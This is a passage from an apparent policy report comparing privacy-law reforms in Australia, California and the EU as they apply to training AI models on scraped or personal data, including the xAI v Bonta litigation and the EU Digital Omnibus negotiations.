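These questions resemble the GDPR's test for legitimate interest, but in the Australian draft no single matter decides the result. Under the GDPR, a developer fails the test if the processing is not necessary, however well it does on the balancing test. The Attorney-General's Department says that a practice may be fair and reasonable even if a person had no choice about it. A developer in Australia could therefore collect more information than it strictly needs and still argue that its conduct was reasonable overall.

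In a 2026 press release, *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age*, the Attorney-General's portfolio says the test would mean that companies "can no longer justify collecting more information than they need", but the draft makes that only one of seven considerations. Ford, in *Australia publishes initial proposals for second wave of Privacy Act reforms*, expects the test to change how companies deploy AI systems, because they could no longer rely only on consent forms and long privacy notices. Rountree and colleagues warn that the test will be hard to apply until the OAIC explains how much weight each consideration carries.

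The draft would weaken the friend's position on sensitive information. It would let an organisation collect such information from a "publicly available document" without consent. The term covers photographs and can include social media posts. A document would count as publicly available even if readers had to pay or open an account, as long as any ordinary member of the public could do so. The OAIC's strongest objection to scraping photographs is that they often contain sensitive information, so collecting them requires consent. The draft would remove that objection for pictures on the open web, leaving the friend to argue that the collection was unfair or unreasonable.

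The draft also narrows what counts as collecting sensitive information. In an example from the Attorney-General's Department, a company that records an order for a halal meal does not collect sensitive information merely because it could infer the customer's religion, but it does once it uses the order to market a religious festival. By the same reasoning, a developer that stores a portrait of someone in religious dress would not automatically collect sensitive information, but it might if it added the person's religion to the caption. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the GDPR more broadly, to cover data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly.

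Other changes would help the friend. Personal information would include anything that "relates to" an identifiable person, instead of being "about" them, and someone could be identifiable without a name if others could recognise them or single them out. The act would still cover her portrait if the caption were deleted. Whether data counted as de-identified would also depend on the time and circumstances, so a collection like I-MED's might qualify today but not later, if new techniques or other information made it possible to identify people in it.

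An organisation would also need consent to "trade" personal information, which includes disclosing it for money. The exception for public documents does not apply to trading. A company that sold a dataset containing the friend's portrait would generally need her permission, even if the picture came from a public website. A nonprofit that gave the dataset away would probably not be trading, but it would still have to meet the fair and reasonable test if the act covered it.

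The new test would apply to information that organisations already hold. If a developer scraped the portrait in 2022 and used it to train another model after the law took effect, that later use would have to be fair and reasonable. The bill would not retrospectively make the original scraping unlawful.

### A limited right to erasure

The draft would give people a right to have "large digital platforms" destroy their personal information on request. To qualify as one, a company would have to provide a social media, messaging or other online service covered by the Online Safety Act. In addition, either its corporate group must earn at least A$500 million a year worldwide or the service must average at least 2.5 million monthly users in Australia. Large AI platforms would be included, according to Information Age's *Australians to gain right to erasure under privacy reforms*.

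The right would cover any personal information the platform holds, including material it got from someone else. The friend could therefore use it against a large AI company that scraped her portrait, but not against a smaller developer, or against a dataset nonprofit that fell outside the definition. California's original deletion right, by contrast, covers only information that a business collected from the consumer.

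A platform could refuse if, after it had taken reasonable steps, destroying the information was still unreasonable or impracticable because of "technical impossibility or infeasibility". Deleting the portrait from a stored dataset should usually be feasible. For a trained model, the developer could argue that removing one picture would mean retraining at enormous cost. The draft provision does not mention trained models, so the friend would first have to establish that the weights hold information relating to her. If they do, the platform would have to prove that the exception applies. A similar exception covers requests to see information. The Attorney-General's Department says a company is unlikely to have taken reasonable steps under that exception if it deliberately designed its system to make compliance impossible. Someone could make the same argument about a developer that kept no record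 of which pictures went into which model.

### Where the reform stands

Consultation on the bill closed on 18 September 2026, and the government said it intended to introduce legislation before the end of the year. The Attorney-General's Department said during the consultation that the bill remained "subject to further consideration by government", so its provisions could still change.

One gap would remain even if parliament passed the draft unchanged. Bright Law's *Privacy reform update September 2026* (2026) points out that the draft keeps the small-business exemption. A developer with a turnover below A$3 million could still scrape the portrait without meeting the new test, unless it traded in the data or lost the exemption for some other reason. This may matter quite a lot for AI, because a small team with little revenue can train or adapt a model and then release it worldwide.

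Businesses are more worried about the cost. In December 2025 the Productivity Commission said the government should weigh the benefits of privacy reform for individuals against the costs to organisations and the effects on innovation and productivity, according to Mallesons' *Seeking to strike the right balance* (2026). The draft does not set a start date, and Rountree and colleagues want businesses to have at least two years to prepare. If the government agrees, a developer could remain under the current APPs until 2028 or later.

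## California extends the CCPA to AI models, 2024 to 2026

Australia's draft bill leaves open whether a trained model's weights can hold information about a person. California's legislature took up that question in 2024 with AB 1008, which added AI systems to the CCPA's list of forms personal information can take. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, along with AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. New CCPA regulations followed in January 2026, and a wider right to deletion begins in January 2027. These changes kept the exclusion for publicly available information, so they help people whose private data ended up in a model much more than they help the friend in the portrait.

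### What AB 1008 changed

Under AB 1008, personal information can exist in physical formats such as paper, in digital formats such as image files, and in "abstract digital formats". These include compressed or encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The law kept the basic test, under which information is personal if it identifies, relates to or could reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or household.

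The June 2024 version went further, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The exclusion for publicly available information would no longer have covered anything that software scraped from websites in bulk. The portrait would then have counted as personal information even though the photographer had posted it openly. The bill's author, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, argued that generative models can repeat their training data and so reveal people's information to strangers without those people knowing.

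A coalition of trade associations replied that public information doesn't become private because of how someone collects it. They said the change would violate the First Amendment right to receive and share information, and could hinder research and public safety work. They were right that a crawler and a human reader get the same facts from a page, but a crawler can collect facts about millions of people, and the French regulator weighed that scale heavily in the Clearview case. Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the provision, and it never became law.

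### Whether weights can be personal information

The June version also listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" as a format for personal information. After opponents said this was confusing, Bauer-Kahan replaced it with the wording about systems that can output personal information.

California's privacy agency supported the amended bill. In a memo to the agency's board, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) argued that the bill only restated existing law. On this reading, a business whose AI system holds personal information must keep no more than it needs and must answer requests to see, correct, delete or stop selling that information. Mahoney cited researchers at Indiana University who gave ChatGPT's programming interface the names and email addresses of some *New York Times* reporters, after which queries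 could produce names and addresses. This is good evidence that a system can output personal information, but weaker evidence of what the original training had left in the weights, because the researchers supplied addresses themselves.

Business groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. In their letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024), they wrote that weights are "just numbers" and contain no personal information, and quoted the Hamburg regulator's discussion paper in support. They also complained that the bill didn't define an AI system. They argued that nobody had ever doubted that the CCPA covered personal information in any format, so the bill could only create confusion.

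The objection about numbers has the same weakness as the Hamburg regulator's argument about tokens, because a digital photograph is also a list of numbers.

Bauer-Kahan's comparison also had a weakness. She likened text models to .zip files and imagined a business that used one to compress people's data and send it to a buyer. The research paper she relied on, according to the California Chamber of Commerce, showed that trained models compress *other* files well because they predict well, not that every model is a compressed copy of its training data. Still, a model may have memorised some people's details without memorising most of its training set.

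The final wording avoids part of this dispute because it depends on what a system can output. But it creates a different problem because, read literally, it also covers a chatbot that can use a search tool to fetch someone's telephone number from a web page and repeat it, even if the chatbot's weights contain nothing about that person.

*Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* (Francis, Do and Gray), an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum think tank, points out that the statute refers to "systems" and not "models". A system can include the software around a model, such as its user interface and filters. A developer might therefore argue that its system can't output a person's details because a filter blocks them. That argument would be much weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can run without the filter.

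### What deletion from a model could mean

Suppose a photo-storage company trains an image generator on its customers' private albums, and the generator draws one customer's face when someone types her name. She gave the company the pictures herself and never made them public, so she can use the CCPA's right to deletion. The company can delete the album from its servers, but it must also decide what to do about the generator.

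A legislative analysis of August 2024 suggested four ways to comply, according to Francis and colleagues:

| Method | What the company would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Block prompts with her name, or pictures of her | The same weights, plus a record of what to block |
| Excluding data | Leave her album out of the training data | Any model it has already trained on the album |
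| Fine-tuning | Train the generator further so that it stops drawing her | Possibly some trace of her face in the weights |
| Editing the weights | Change the parameters that produce her face | Possibly some trace, depending on how well the edit works |

If filtering is enough, the company can comply cheaply and keep its model. The analysis supports that reading, because all four methods are meant to stop the system from producing the information. But a regulator might decide that the model itself contains the customer's information, in which case a filter might not satisfy her request. Francis and colleagues add that buying or licensing such a model could bring the same duties as buying a database of personal information. The customer could then perhaps also tell the company not to sell a model that can draw her.

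Mahoney's memo did not explain how the CCPA applies to the model itself. The statute leaves this to the attorney general and the privacy agency, who can settle it through guidance, regulations or enforcement.

Before asking for deletion, a person has to find out that a company trained on their data. Researchers at two Californian universities tried to find out by sending requests to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed their question about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. Experts at NYU, UCLA and USC asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to confirm that Californians have a right to know whether a business used their personal information to train generative AI.

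AB 1008 concerns the formats personal information can take. It doesn't help the friend in the portrait, because California probably doesn't treat her openly posted portrait as personal information in any format.

### The regulations in force since January 2026

The privacy agency's draft regulations of March 2024, as Mahoney described them, would in some situations have let people opt out of the use of their information to train "automated decisionmaking technology". They would also have required developers of large language models trained on personal information to submit risk assessments to the agency.

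The agency narrowed the rules considerably before its board adopted them in July 2025. Critics had said the agency was exceeding its powers. It disagreed but removed the references to "artificial intelligence", according to Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*. It also narrowed the definition of automated decisionmaking technology. Earlier drafts covered tools that substantially helped a person decide, while the final rules cover only those that replace human decision-making or come close to it. The opt-out now applies when a business uses such a tool to make a significant decision about someone, for example on a loan, a home, a job or medical treatment, but it doesn't apply to training.

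A business must still assess the risks before it uses personal information to train either of these:

- **Decision tools:** technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in a significant decision about a consumer.
- **Identification tools:** technology that recognises faces or emotions, verifies identity, or otherwise identifies or profiles people from physical or biological characteristics.

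"Training" includes fine-tuning a model as well as building its first version. The regulations give the example of a company that extracts faceprints from consumers' photographs to train facial recognition software. Everalbum did much the same with its users' photographs, so a company that did this today would first have to carry out an assessment.

An ordinary language model fits neither description because it learns to predict text, which doesn't by itself decide who gets a loan or identify anyone's face. But a bank that fine-tunes the model on customers' files so it can reject loan applications without human review would be covered.

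A business that makes a decision tool available to another business must supply the facts the other business needs for its own risk assessment. But Francis and Gluck note that the regulations don't clarify whether this applies to a model's original developer if it never intended its technology for such decisions.

A language-model developer also needs a risk assessment if it sells personal information or, with some exceptions for employees' data, processes sensitive personal information. A chatbot company that trains on users' conversations about their illnesses would probably come under the rule on sensitive information. A company that trains only on public web pages has a better argument that it needs no assessment, because the CCPA may not treat the pages as personal information.

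The assessment must state a specific purpose, and "to improve our services" is too general. The business must record the minimum information it needs for that purpose, where the information comes from, roughly how many people it affects and which safeguards it plans. It then weighs the risks to privacy against the benefits to consumers, the public and itself. The regulator or the attorney general can demand the report, but the business does not have to include the harms it identified, which makes it harder to judge whether it weighed them properly.

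The business must finish the assessment before starting a new activity. The rules on automated decisions have a later deadline of 1 January 2027 for businesses already using the technology. The regulations also require cybersecurity audits from some businesses, with the earliest due by April 2028.

### Deletion of information from third parties

Under the CCPA's original right to deletion, a company could refuse to delete information it had bought from someone else, even if it had added that information to a file on one of its own customers. A new law, SB 923, extends the right to cover this information. Newsom signed it on 27 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey already had the broader right.

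From January, the developer can no longer refuse the friend's deletion request on the ground that it got the portrait from the photographer's website. It can still reply that the portrait is publicly available and so isn't personal information. The agency's executive director, Tom Kemp, therefore wasn't quite right about scraped material when he said the law would bring "deletion, no matter how the business got that information in the first place".

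The result changes if the friend agreed to have her portrait shown only in a private gallery for the photographer's clients, and someone copies the gallery and sells it to a dataset company, which resells it to the developer. Neither company dealt with her, so under the old rule she couldn't make them delete the picture. Under SB 923 she probably can, if the CCPA covers the companies and no exception applies. AB 1008 also extends the CCPA to systems that can output personal information, so she could ask the developer to stop its model from reproducing the portrait.

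SB 923 may also help people against face-search companies such as Clearview, because the exclusion doesn't cover biometric information collected without a person's knowledge. A Californian could therefore ask such a company to delete the template of her face. The company might answer that it calculated the template and never "collected" it. It would be odd for that defense to succeed under a rule about secretly gathered biometrics, but the point is arguable.

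Businesses may keep a suppression list, a record of people whose information they should not add again. This matters for AI developers because many collect data repeatedly, and a picture they delete today could return when they next buy data or crawl the web. As with an output filter, the drawback is that the company must keep some information about a person to recognise her later.

SB 923 also makes requests easier to send. An online-only business that deals directly with consumers could previously offer just an email address but must now provide a web form or something similar, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

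### One request to every data broker

People may not know which companies sell their information. California's Delete Act lets them make a single request to data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, instead of writing to each one. They submit the request through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which registered brokers must check regularly. Another 2026 law, AB 883, shortens the maximum interval between checks from 45 days to 30, according to WilmerHale.

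A request through DROP could keep her details out of future datasets that AI companies buy from brokers. It wouldn't retrieve copies that brokers have already sold, and it wouldn't apply to a developer that scrapes material for its own models and sells none of it, because that developer isn't a broker.

The friend could try using the platform against a company that sells portrait datasets, but she would again face the exclusion for publicly available information. A customer whose photo-storage company had sold her private albums to a broker would have a much better case.

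### Summaries of training data under AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their own websites. The law is separate from the CCPA and gives nobody a right to have data deleted. It covers systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open weights. A company must also comply if it substantially modifies another developer's model, for example through fine-tuning that materially changes how the model performs. Certain security, aviation and defence systems are exempt.

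The summary must cover twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) sets out:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. The number of data points, as a range if necessary
4. The types of data points
5. Whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
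6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning information about groups
9. How and why the developer cleaned or altered them
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. When the developer first used the datasets
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data, which software generates

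The photographer and the friend would both find their concerns on this list, but they may not learn much from the answers. Almost any large collection of web pages includes copyrighted material, so a "yes" on the fifth topic doesn't show that the portrait was in the collection. The seventh topic uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, so a developer that scraped only public pages could perhaps answer "no" while holding millions of named portraits. The EU's template is more useful to website owners because it requires larger providers to list the domains from which they took the most content.

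The first summaries were short and general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* groups its sources into public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, totaling trillions of tokens. It covers OpenAI's systems together and dates the start of data collection to around 2018. Anthropic also published a summary. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that neither company came close to detailing particular datasets. An illustrator might find a lead in one of these summaries, such as a named source or a range of dates, but can't search it for a particular drawing.

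AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. A legislative analysis identified the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it, and the state Justice Department has asked for money for enforcement. It would be harder for a court to decide how much detail a "high-level summary" needs to be adequate.

### xAI v Bonta

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It posted a brief summary of its own the next day, but argued that full compliance would expose its trade secrets. The company claimed that the statute was unconstitutional because it took xAI's property without compensation, compelled speech in breach of the First Amendment, and was too vague to follow.

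On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal court for central California, refused to block enforcement while the case continued. PPC Land (2026) reports that he accepted xAI's right to sue because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against the company. On the property claim, Bernal agreed that a dataset could be a trade secret. But xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general and had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive.

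The speech claim came closer to succeeding. A law that requires a company to disclose information to the public normally has to pass a very demanding test, but courts are more lenient about commercial speech. Bernal thought the summaries probably qualified as commercial speech, since they help potential customers choose between products. California therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. xAI said it was far from clear that its trade secrets had any value to consumers, but Bernal found it hard to believe that nobody could use information about the datasets to judge a model. The company also claimed that California was trying to influence the views its models express. Bernal saw nothing in the statute to support this. He wrote that before relying on a model, someone might simply want to know whether its developer had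 trained it on certain medical data.

Bernal left room for a different result later if evidence shows that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the state could achieve its aim by requiring less. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its speech claim, but an injunction requires that success be likely. He found the vagueness claim less persuasive, noting that xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

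The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California answered that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI still hadn't identified a secret it would have to reveal. The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state and argued in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) for a relaxed test when a law promotes accurate information about commercial products.

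California's two main arguments are in tension. Summaries as general as OpenAI's probably reveal no trade secrets, but they also give consumers little help in comparing models. If California demanded enough detail to make comparison easy, xAI's complaint about secrets would become more plausible. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

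The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. It will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until then. Developers must publish their summaries in the meantime. xAI is challenging the law only as it applies to xAI, so a win on appeal would not automatically release OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer from the duty.

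## The dispute over legitimate interest in the EU, 2025 to 2026

By the end of 2024, European regulators had accepted that legitimate interest could justify training a model on personal data, but they had not approved any particular company's reliance on it. In May 2025 a German court provisionally approved Meta's. That November the European Commission proposed adding an article on AI to the GDPR. The member states removed the article, then restored it in a different form in October 2026, but neither version is law yet.

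### The Cologne ruling on Meta

In April 2025 Meta revived the training plan it had paused the year before. From 27 May it would train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts and on what people typed to its AI assistant. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from using the posts. The court refused on 23 May.

The judges applied the GDPR's three conditions for legitimate interest. They readily found the first met, since developing an AI system is a lawful commercial aim. On necessity, they accepted that training requires very large amounts of data, which nobody can reliably anonymise in full, and they saw no equally effective method that was less intrusive.

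In the balancing test, the court acknowledged that the posts would include data about children and people without accounts, but it gave more weight to the limits on Meta's plan. Meta would use only posts that search engines could already find, and the training data would not include identifiers such as users' names, email addresses or postal addresses. Users had several weeks' notice and could object through a form or make their posts private. Ireland's regulator had also decided not to intervene.

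Sensitive data was the hardest part. Someone who writes about their own illness in a public post has "manifestly made public" that fact, so an exception to Article 9's prohibition on processing such data applies. The exception doesn't cover posts about somebody else's illness. For those posts, the court relied on a 2019 ruling on search engines and held that the prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data.

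This is the weakest part of the judgment. A search engine points to pages that others control, whereas Meta chose to copy the posts into a training set for its own product. The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling that one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under the prohibition. The people this reasoning affects most are the least likely to ask for removal, because many won't know they appear in someone else's post.

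The photographer's friend would be in that position if the portrait were on a public Instagram account. She couldn't make the post private, and taking her name out of the caption would still leave her face in the portrait.

The Cologne court made only a summary assessment, as is usual in urgent proceedings, and no appeal was possible. The ruling does not bind other courts. After the judgment, Hamburg's privacy regulator dropped its own urgent procedure against Meta. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because SOMI had waited too long to claim urgency. The Schleswig court did not decide whether the training was lawful.

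### Article 88c, clause by clause

The Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to make the EU's digital laws simpler and cheaper to follow, on 19 November 2025. The proposed Article 88c of the GDPR covers AI. A February 2026 negotiating document, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), reproduces the Commission's wording:

| Wording | Effect |
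|---|---|
| Processing "necessary for the interests of the controller" | Keeps the necessity condition, but leaves out the interests of third parties, which the GDPR currently allows a company to rely on |
| "in the context of the development and operation" of an AI system or model | Covers running a chatbot as well as training it |
| "may be pursued for legitimate interests", "where appropriate" | Allows a company to rely on legitimate interest without guaranteeing that it will succeed |
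| "except where other Union or national laws explicitly require consent" | Lets a member state insist on consent |
| Not where the person's interests or rights override the company's, "in particular where the data subject is a child" | Keeps the balancing test |

A second paragraph lists safeguards. A company would have to respect data minimisation when it chooses sources and trains and tests the model. It would have to prevent the disclosure of personal data left in the model (the draft reads "non-disclosure", presumably by mistake) and tell people more about what it is doing. It would also have to give people an "unconditional right to object".

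That last safeguard would have improved on Article 21, because the friend could have objected without giving reasons and the developer could not have overruled her. But the draft doesn't cover what an objection would mean for a model already trained on her picture.

The Commission's explanatory preamble adds some factors for the balancing test. One is whether the processing benefits society, for instance by helping to detect bias. Another is whether the developer respects "technical indications" on a website that limit the use of its data for AI. The photographer's robots.txt file could therefore have counted in the friend's favour.

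### The exception for sensitive data

The Omnibus also contains a new exception to Article 9, for sensitive data that ends up in an AI dataset or model although the developer doesn't need it. The developer would have three duties:

1. It must take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data.
2. If it finds some anyway, in the dataset or in the model, it must remove them.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

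The preamble lists re-engineering a model as an example of disproportionate effort. The exception would not cover a developer that needs the sensitive data for its purpose, such as one training a diagnostic model on medical records.

If the friend wore religious dress in the portrait, the developer could therefore keep a model trained on it, as long as the developer had tried to avoid such pictures and blocked outputs that revealed her religion. The exception would give courts a firmer basis than the one the Cologne judges had to construct. But developers would have to remove only the data they identify, so a company that searches less thoroughly would have to delete less.

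### From the joint opinion to Article 88bis

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. The EDPB's summary of the opinion, *Digital Omnibus*, says the two bodies saw no need for an article on AI because Opinion 28/2024 had already said that legitimate interest may be used in some cases. PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections* reports that they told legislators to refer expressly to the three-step test if the article was kept. They welcomed the aim of the sensitive data exception, but wanted a clearer scope and safeguards throughout a system's life.

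The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, explicitly opposed adding Article 88c in their second compromise text, dated 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But Tar and Newman (2026) reported that a text of 21 May included new language suggesting that AI development may rely on legitimate interest. By June, what remained of the idea was mostly in the non-binding preamble and in plans for EDPB guidance, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

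Businesses wanted the article restored. In September the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) complained that a mention in the preamble would not give companies certainty and could lead to different interpretations across the member states. The same month, a leaked draft from Ireland, which was chairing the negotiations, alarmed privacy campaigners. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

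Governments disagreed too. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real people's data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR is supposed to be neutral between technologies and should not single out AI. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark pushed for further changes to the rules. Some countries had campaigned for a right to object, and the latest draft included one.

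On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed its position, which restored the AI provision as Article 88bis. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that under the new article a company may process personal data to develop or operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test remains because the new article refers to Article 6(1)(f), which includes that test.

### How the versions compare

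| | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council draft, April 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on AI | 88c | None | 88bis |
| Right to object | Unconditional | As in Article 21 today | As in Article 21 today, with an express reference |
| Minimisation | Named as a safeguard for choosing sources, training and testing | The GDPR's general duty | The GDPR's general duty, with a reference to safeguards |
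| Sensitive data | Avoid, remove, or block if removal takes disproportionate effort | Only incidental and leftover data; excludes what people type into prompts | Only incidental and leftover data; delete, or block if deletion is technically impossible |
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged | Unchanged, but with a new article on pseudonymised data |

The Council brought back the permission but not the unconditional right to object that accompanied it in the Commission's version, so the Commission's version was better for the friend on this point.

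Accounts differ on whether the Council's safeguards add anything. Cornelißen reports that the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. In *AI* (2026), a statement issued two days after the agreement, noyb replies that Article 21, on the right to object, and Article 24, on putting the GDPR's duties into practice, apply anyway. noyb is right about developers that rely on legitimate interest, because people can already object to that. But Article 21 doesn't currently cover processing based on a contract. If Cornelißen is correct, a customer would gain the right to object when a company claims that her contract allows it to train on her data.

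Losing the explicit wording on minimisation probably matters less. Article 5 already limits a company to the data it needs, and the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines of July 2026 explain how this applies to AI. Under the draft, a developer should consider synthetic data before collecting real data, and exclude websites that typically contain certain kinds of information. After collection, it could replace some of the real data with synthetic data where feasible. The Commission's wording would have stated the general duty more prominently, but without this detail.

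The April draft was the most careful about sensitive data. Its preamble, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), limits the exception to data that the company never intended to process. The company would need procedures to monitor its safeguards and show that they work. This would partly solve the problem of companies not looking for sensitive data, because a developer that never searched its dataset would have trouble showing that its safeguards work.

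### How Germany voted

noyb says that the Council approved the text "with the support of Germany and other EU powerhouses". But Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against it, together with Austria and Estonia. Cornelißen gives the same three countries but takes them from Rudl's article, so the two reports count as one source.

Germany most likely voted no. Rudl's account is the more convincing because he names every opponent and, citing government circles, gives Germany's reason, which was that Berlin had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes beforehand. His account also fits Germany's actions a few weeks earlier, when it held up a vote so that it could propose exempting certain companies, nonprofits and individuals from the GDPR.

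Germany's vote doesn't mean that it opposes AI training. Ströbele Romero describes Germany as the country pressing hardest for changes to the GDPR, and none of these accounts links its vote to Article 88bis. noyb's sentence is misleading about the vote, though it may have been describing Germany's general attitude to the reform. Three countries with about a fifth of the EU's population could not have blocked the text, since that normally takes at least four countries with more than 35 per cent of the population.

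### Confirming the law or changing it

The supporters' best argument is about legal uncertainty. Neither the EDPB's opinion nor the Cologne judgment binds a regulator in another country, so a developer that trains lawfully in one member state could face an order in the next. Large companies can afford to litigate for years, while a startup may give up or train elsewhere. The think tank CERRE considers the article a real gain for this reason. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) says the article would remove significant legal uncertainty by confirming that large-scale training does not always need consent. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input, though the report says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

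Supporters also say that the article only confirms existing law. If so, it removes little uncertainty, because few regulators still argue that AI training can never rest on legitimate interest. Companies and regulators mostly disagree about how much data is necessary and whose interests prevail, and Article 88c leaves both questions open. CERRE warns that "where appropriate" is ambiguous, that nobody has defined the "operation" of AI, and that letting member states require consent could bring back the differences between countries. The sensitive data exception would probably help developers more, since it addresses a prohibition that legitimate interest cannot overcome.

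noyb argues that the Council's text would make AI companies' interests prevail automatically. Companies could use data collected over decades, including data about people who were never their customers, with "virtually no restrictions". The group expects American companies to benefit most, because few European ones have as much data or money. CERRE, which otherwise likes the reform, shares some of this concern and warns that several of the Omnibus measures could strengthen large incumbents.

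The wording doesn't support the claim that companies would win automatically. The Commission's draft expressly excepts cases where the person's interests override the company's, and the Council's article refers back to a legal basis that includes the same test. noyb itself reported in *Digital Omnibus*, about the joint opinion, that companies would still need to apply the three-step test under Article 88c. Old data would also still be subject to purpose limitation, so a social network could not assume it may train on messages that it collected years ago only to deliver them.

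noyb has a better argument about how people would use the article in practice. A company now has to persuade a regulator that training is a legitimate interest at all. With AI named in the statute, it would start with that point nearly settled, and a judge might take this as a sign that legislators wanted training to go ahead. The phrase "in the context of" AI is also broad enough for a company to try it on an ordinary advertising system with an AI component. Legislators could reduce both risks by following the authorities' advice and writing the three steps into the article.

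### Pseudonymised data and EDPS v SRB

A developer needs no legal basis for data that aren't personal, so the Commission's plan to change the definition of personal data could have mattered more than Article 88c. The plan followed the Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It pseudonymised some of the comments by replacing each commenter's name with a code, kept the key to the codes, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

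The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If Deloitte had no reasonable means of finding out who wrote a comment, the comment might not be personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about possible recipients when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them. The case concerned the EU institutions' own data protection rules, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

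The Commission proposed that information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, which resembles the Court's ruling. It also proposed that the information would not become personal for that organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person. This is less strict than the ruling, under which data passed to someone who can identify the people can also be personal, indirectly, for the organisation that passed it on. The EDPB and the EDPS strongly urged legislators to reject the change, which they said went beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

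Suppose a company sells its customers' chat logs to an AI developer after replacing each name with a code. Under the Commission's definition, a developer with no realistic way to identify the customers could have trained on the logs without needing a legal basis, and the customers would have had no GDPR rights against it. But people often mention their employer, street or illness in a chat, so replacing names with codes may not be enough to prevent identification. The change would have done little for a developer that scraped the friend's portrait, because the file contains both her face and her name.

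According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, the Council's first compromise text appeared to remove the new definition. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments kept to this in October. Part of the idea survives in a new Article 25a. Cornelißen explains that pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind them. If that party passes the data to someone who can, the data protection rules for personal data apply again, and a contractor working on another company's behalf always remains under the GDPR.

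This version is closer to *EDPS v SRB* because it covers what happens when data are passed on. It could still let the developer train on the chat logs without being subject to the GDPR. The seller would remain fully subject to it, and would have to tell its customers where their conversations were being sent.

### The negotiations in Parliament

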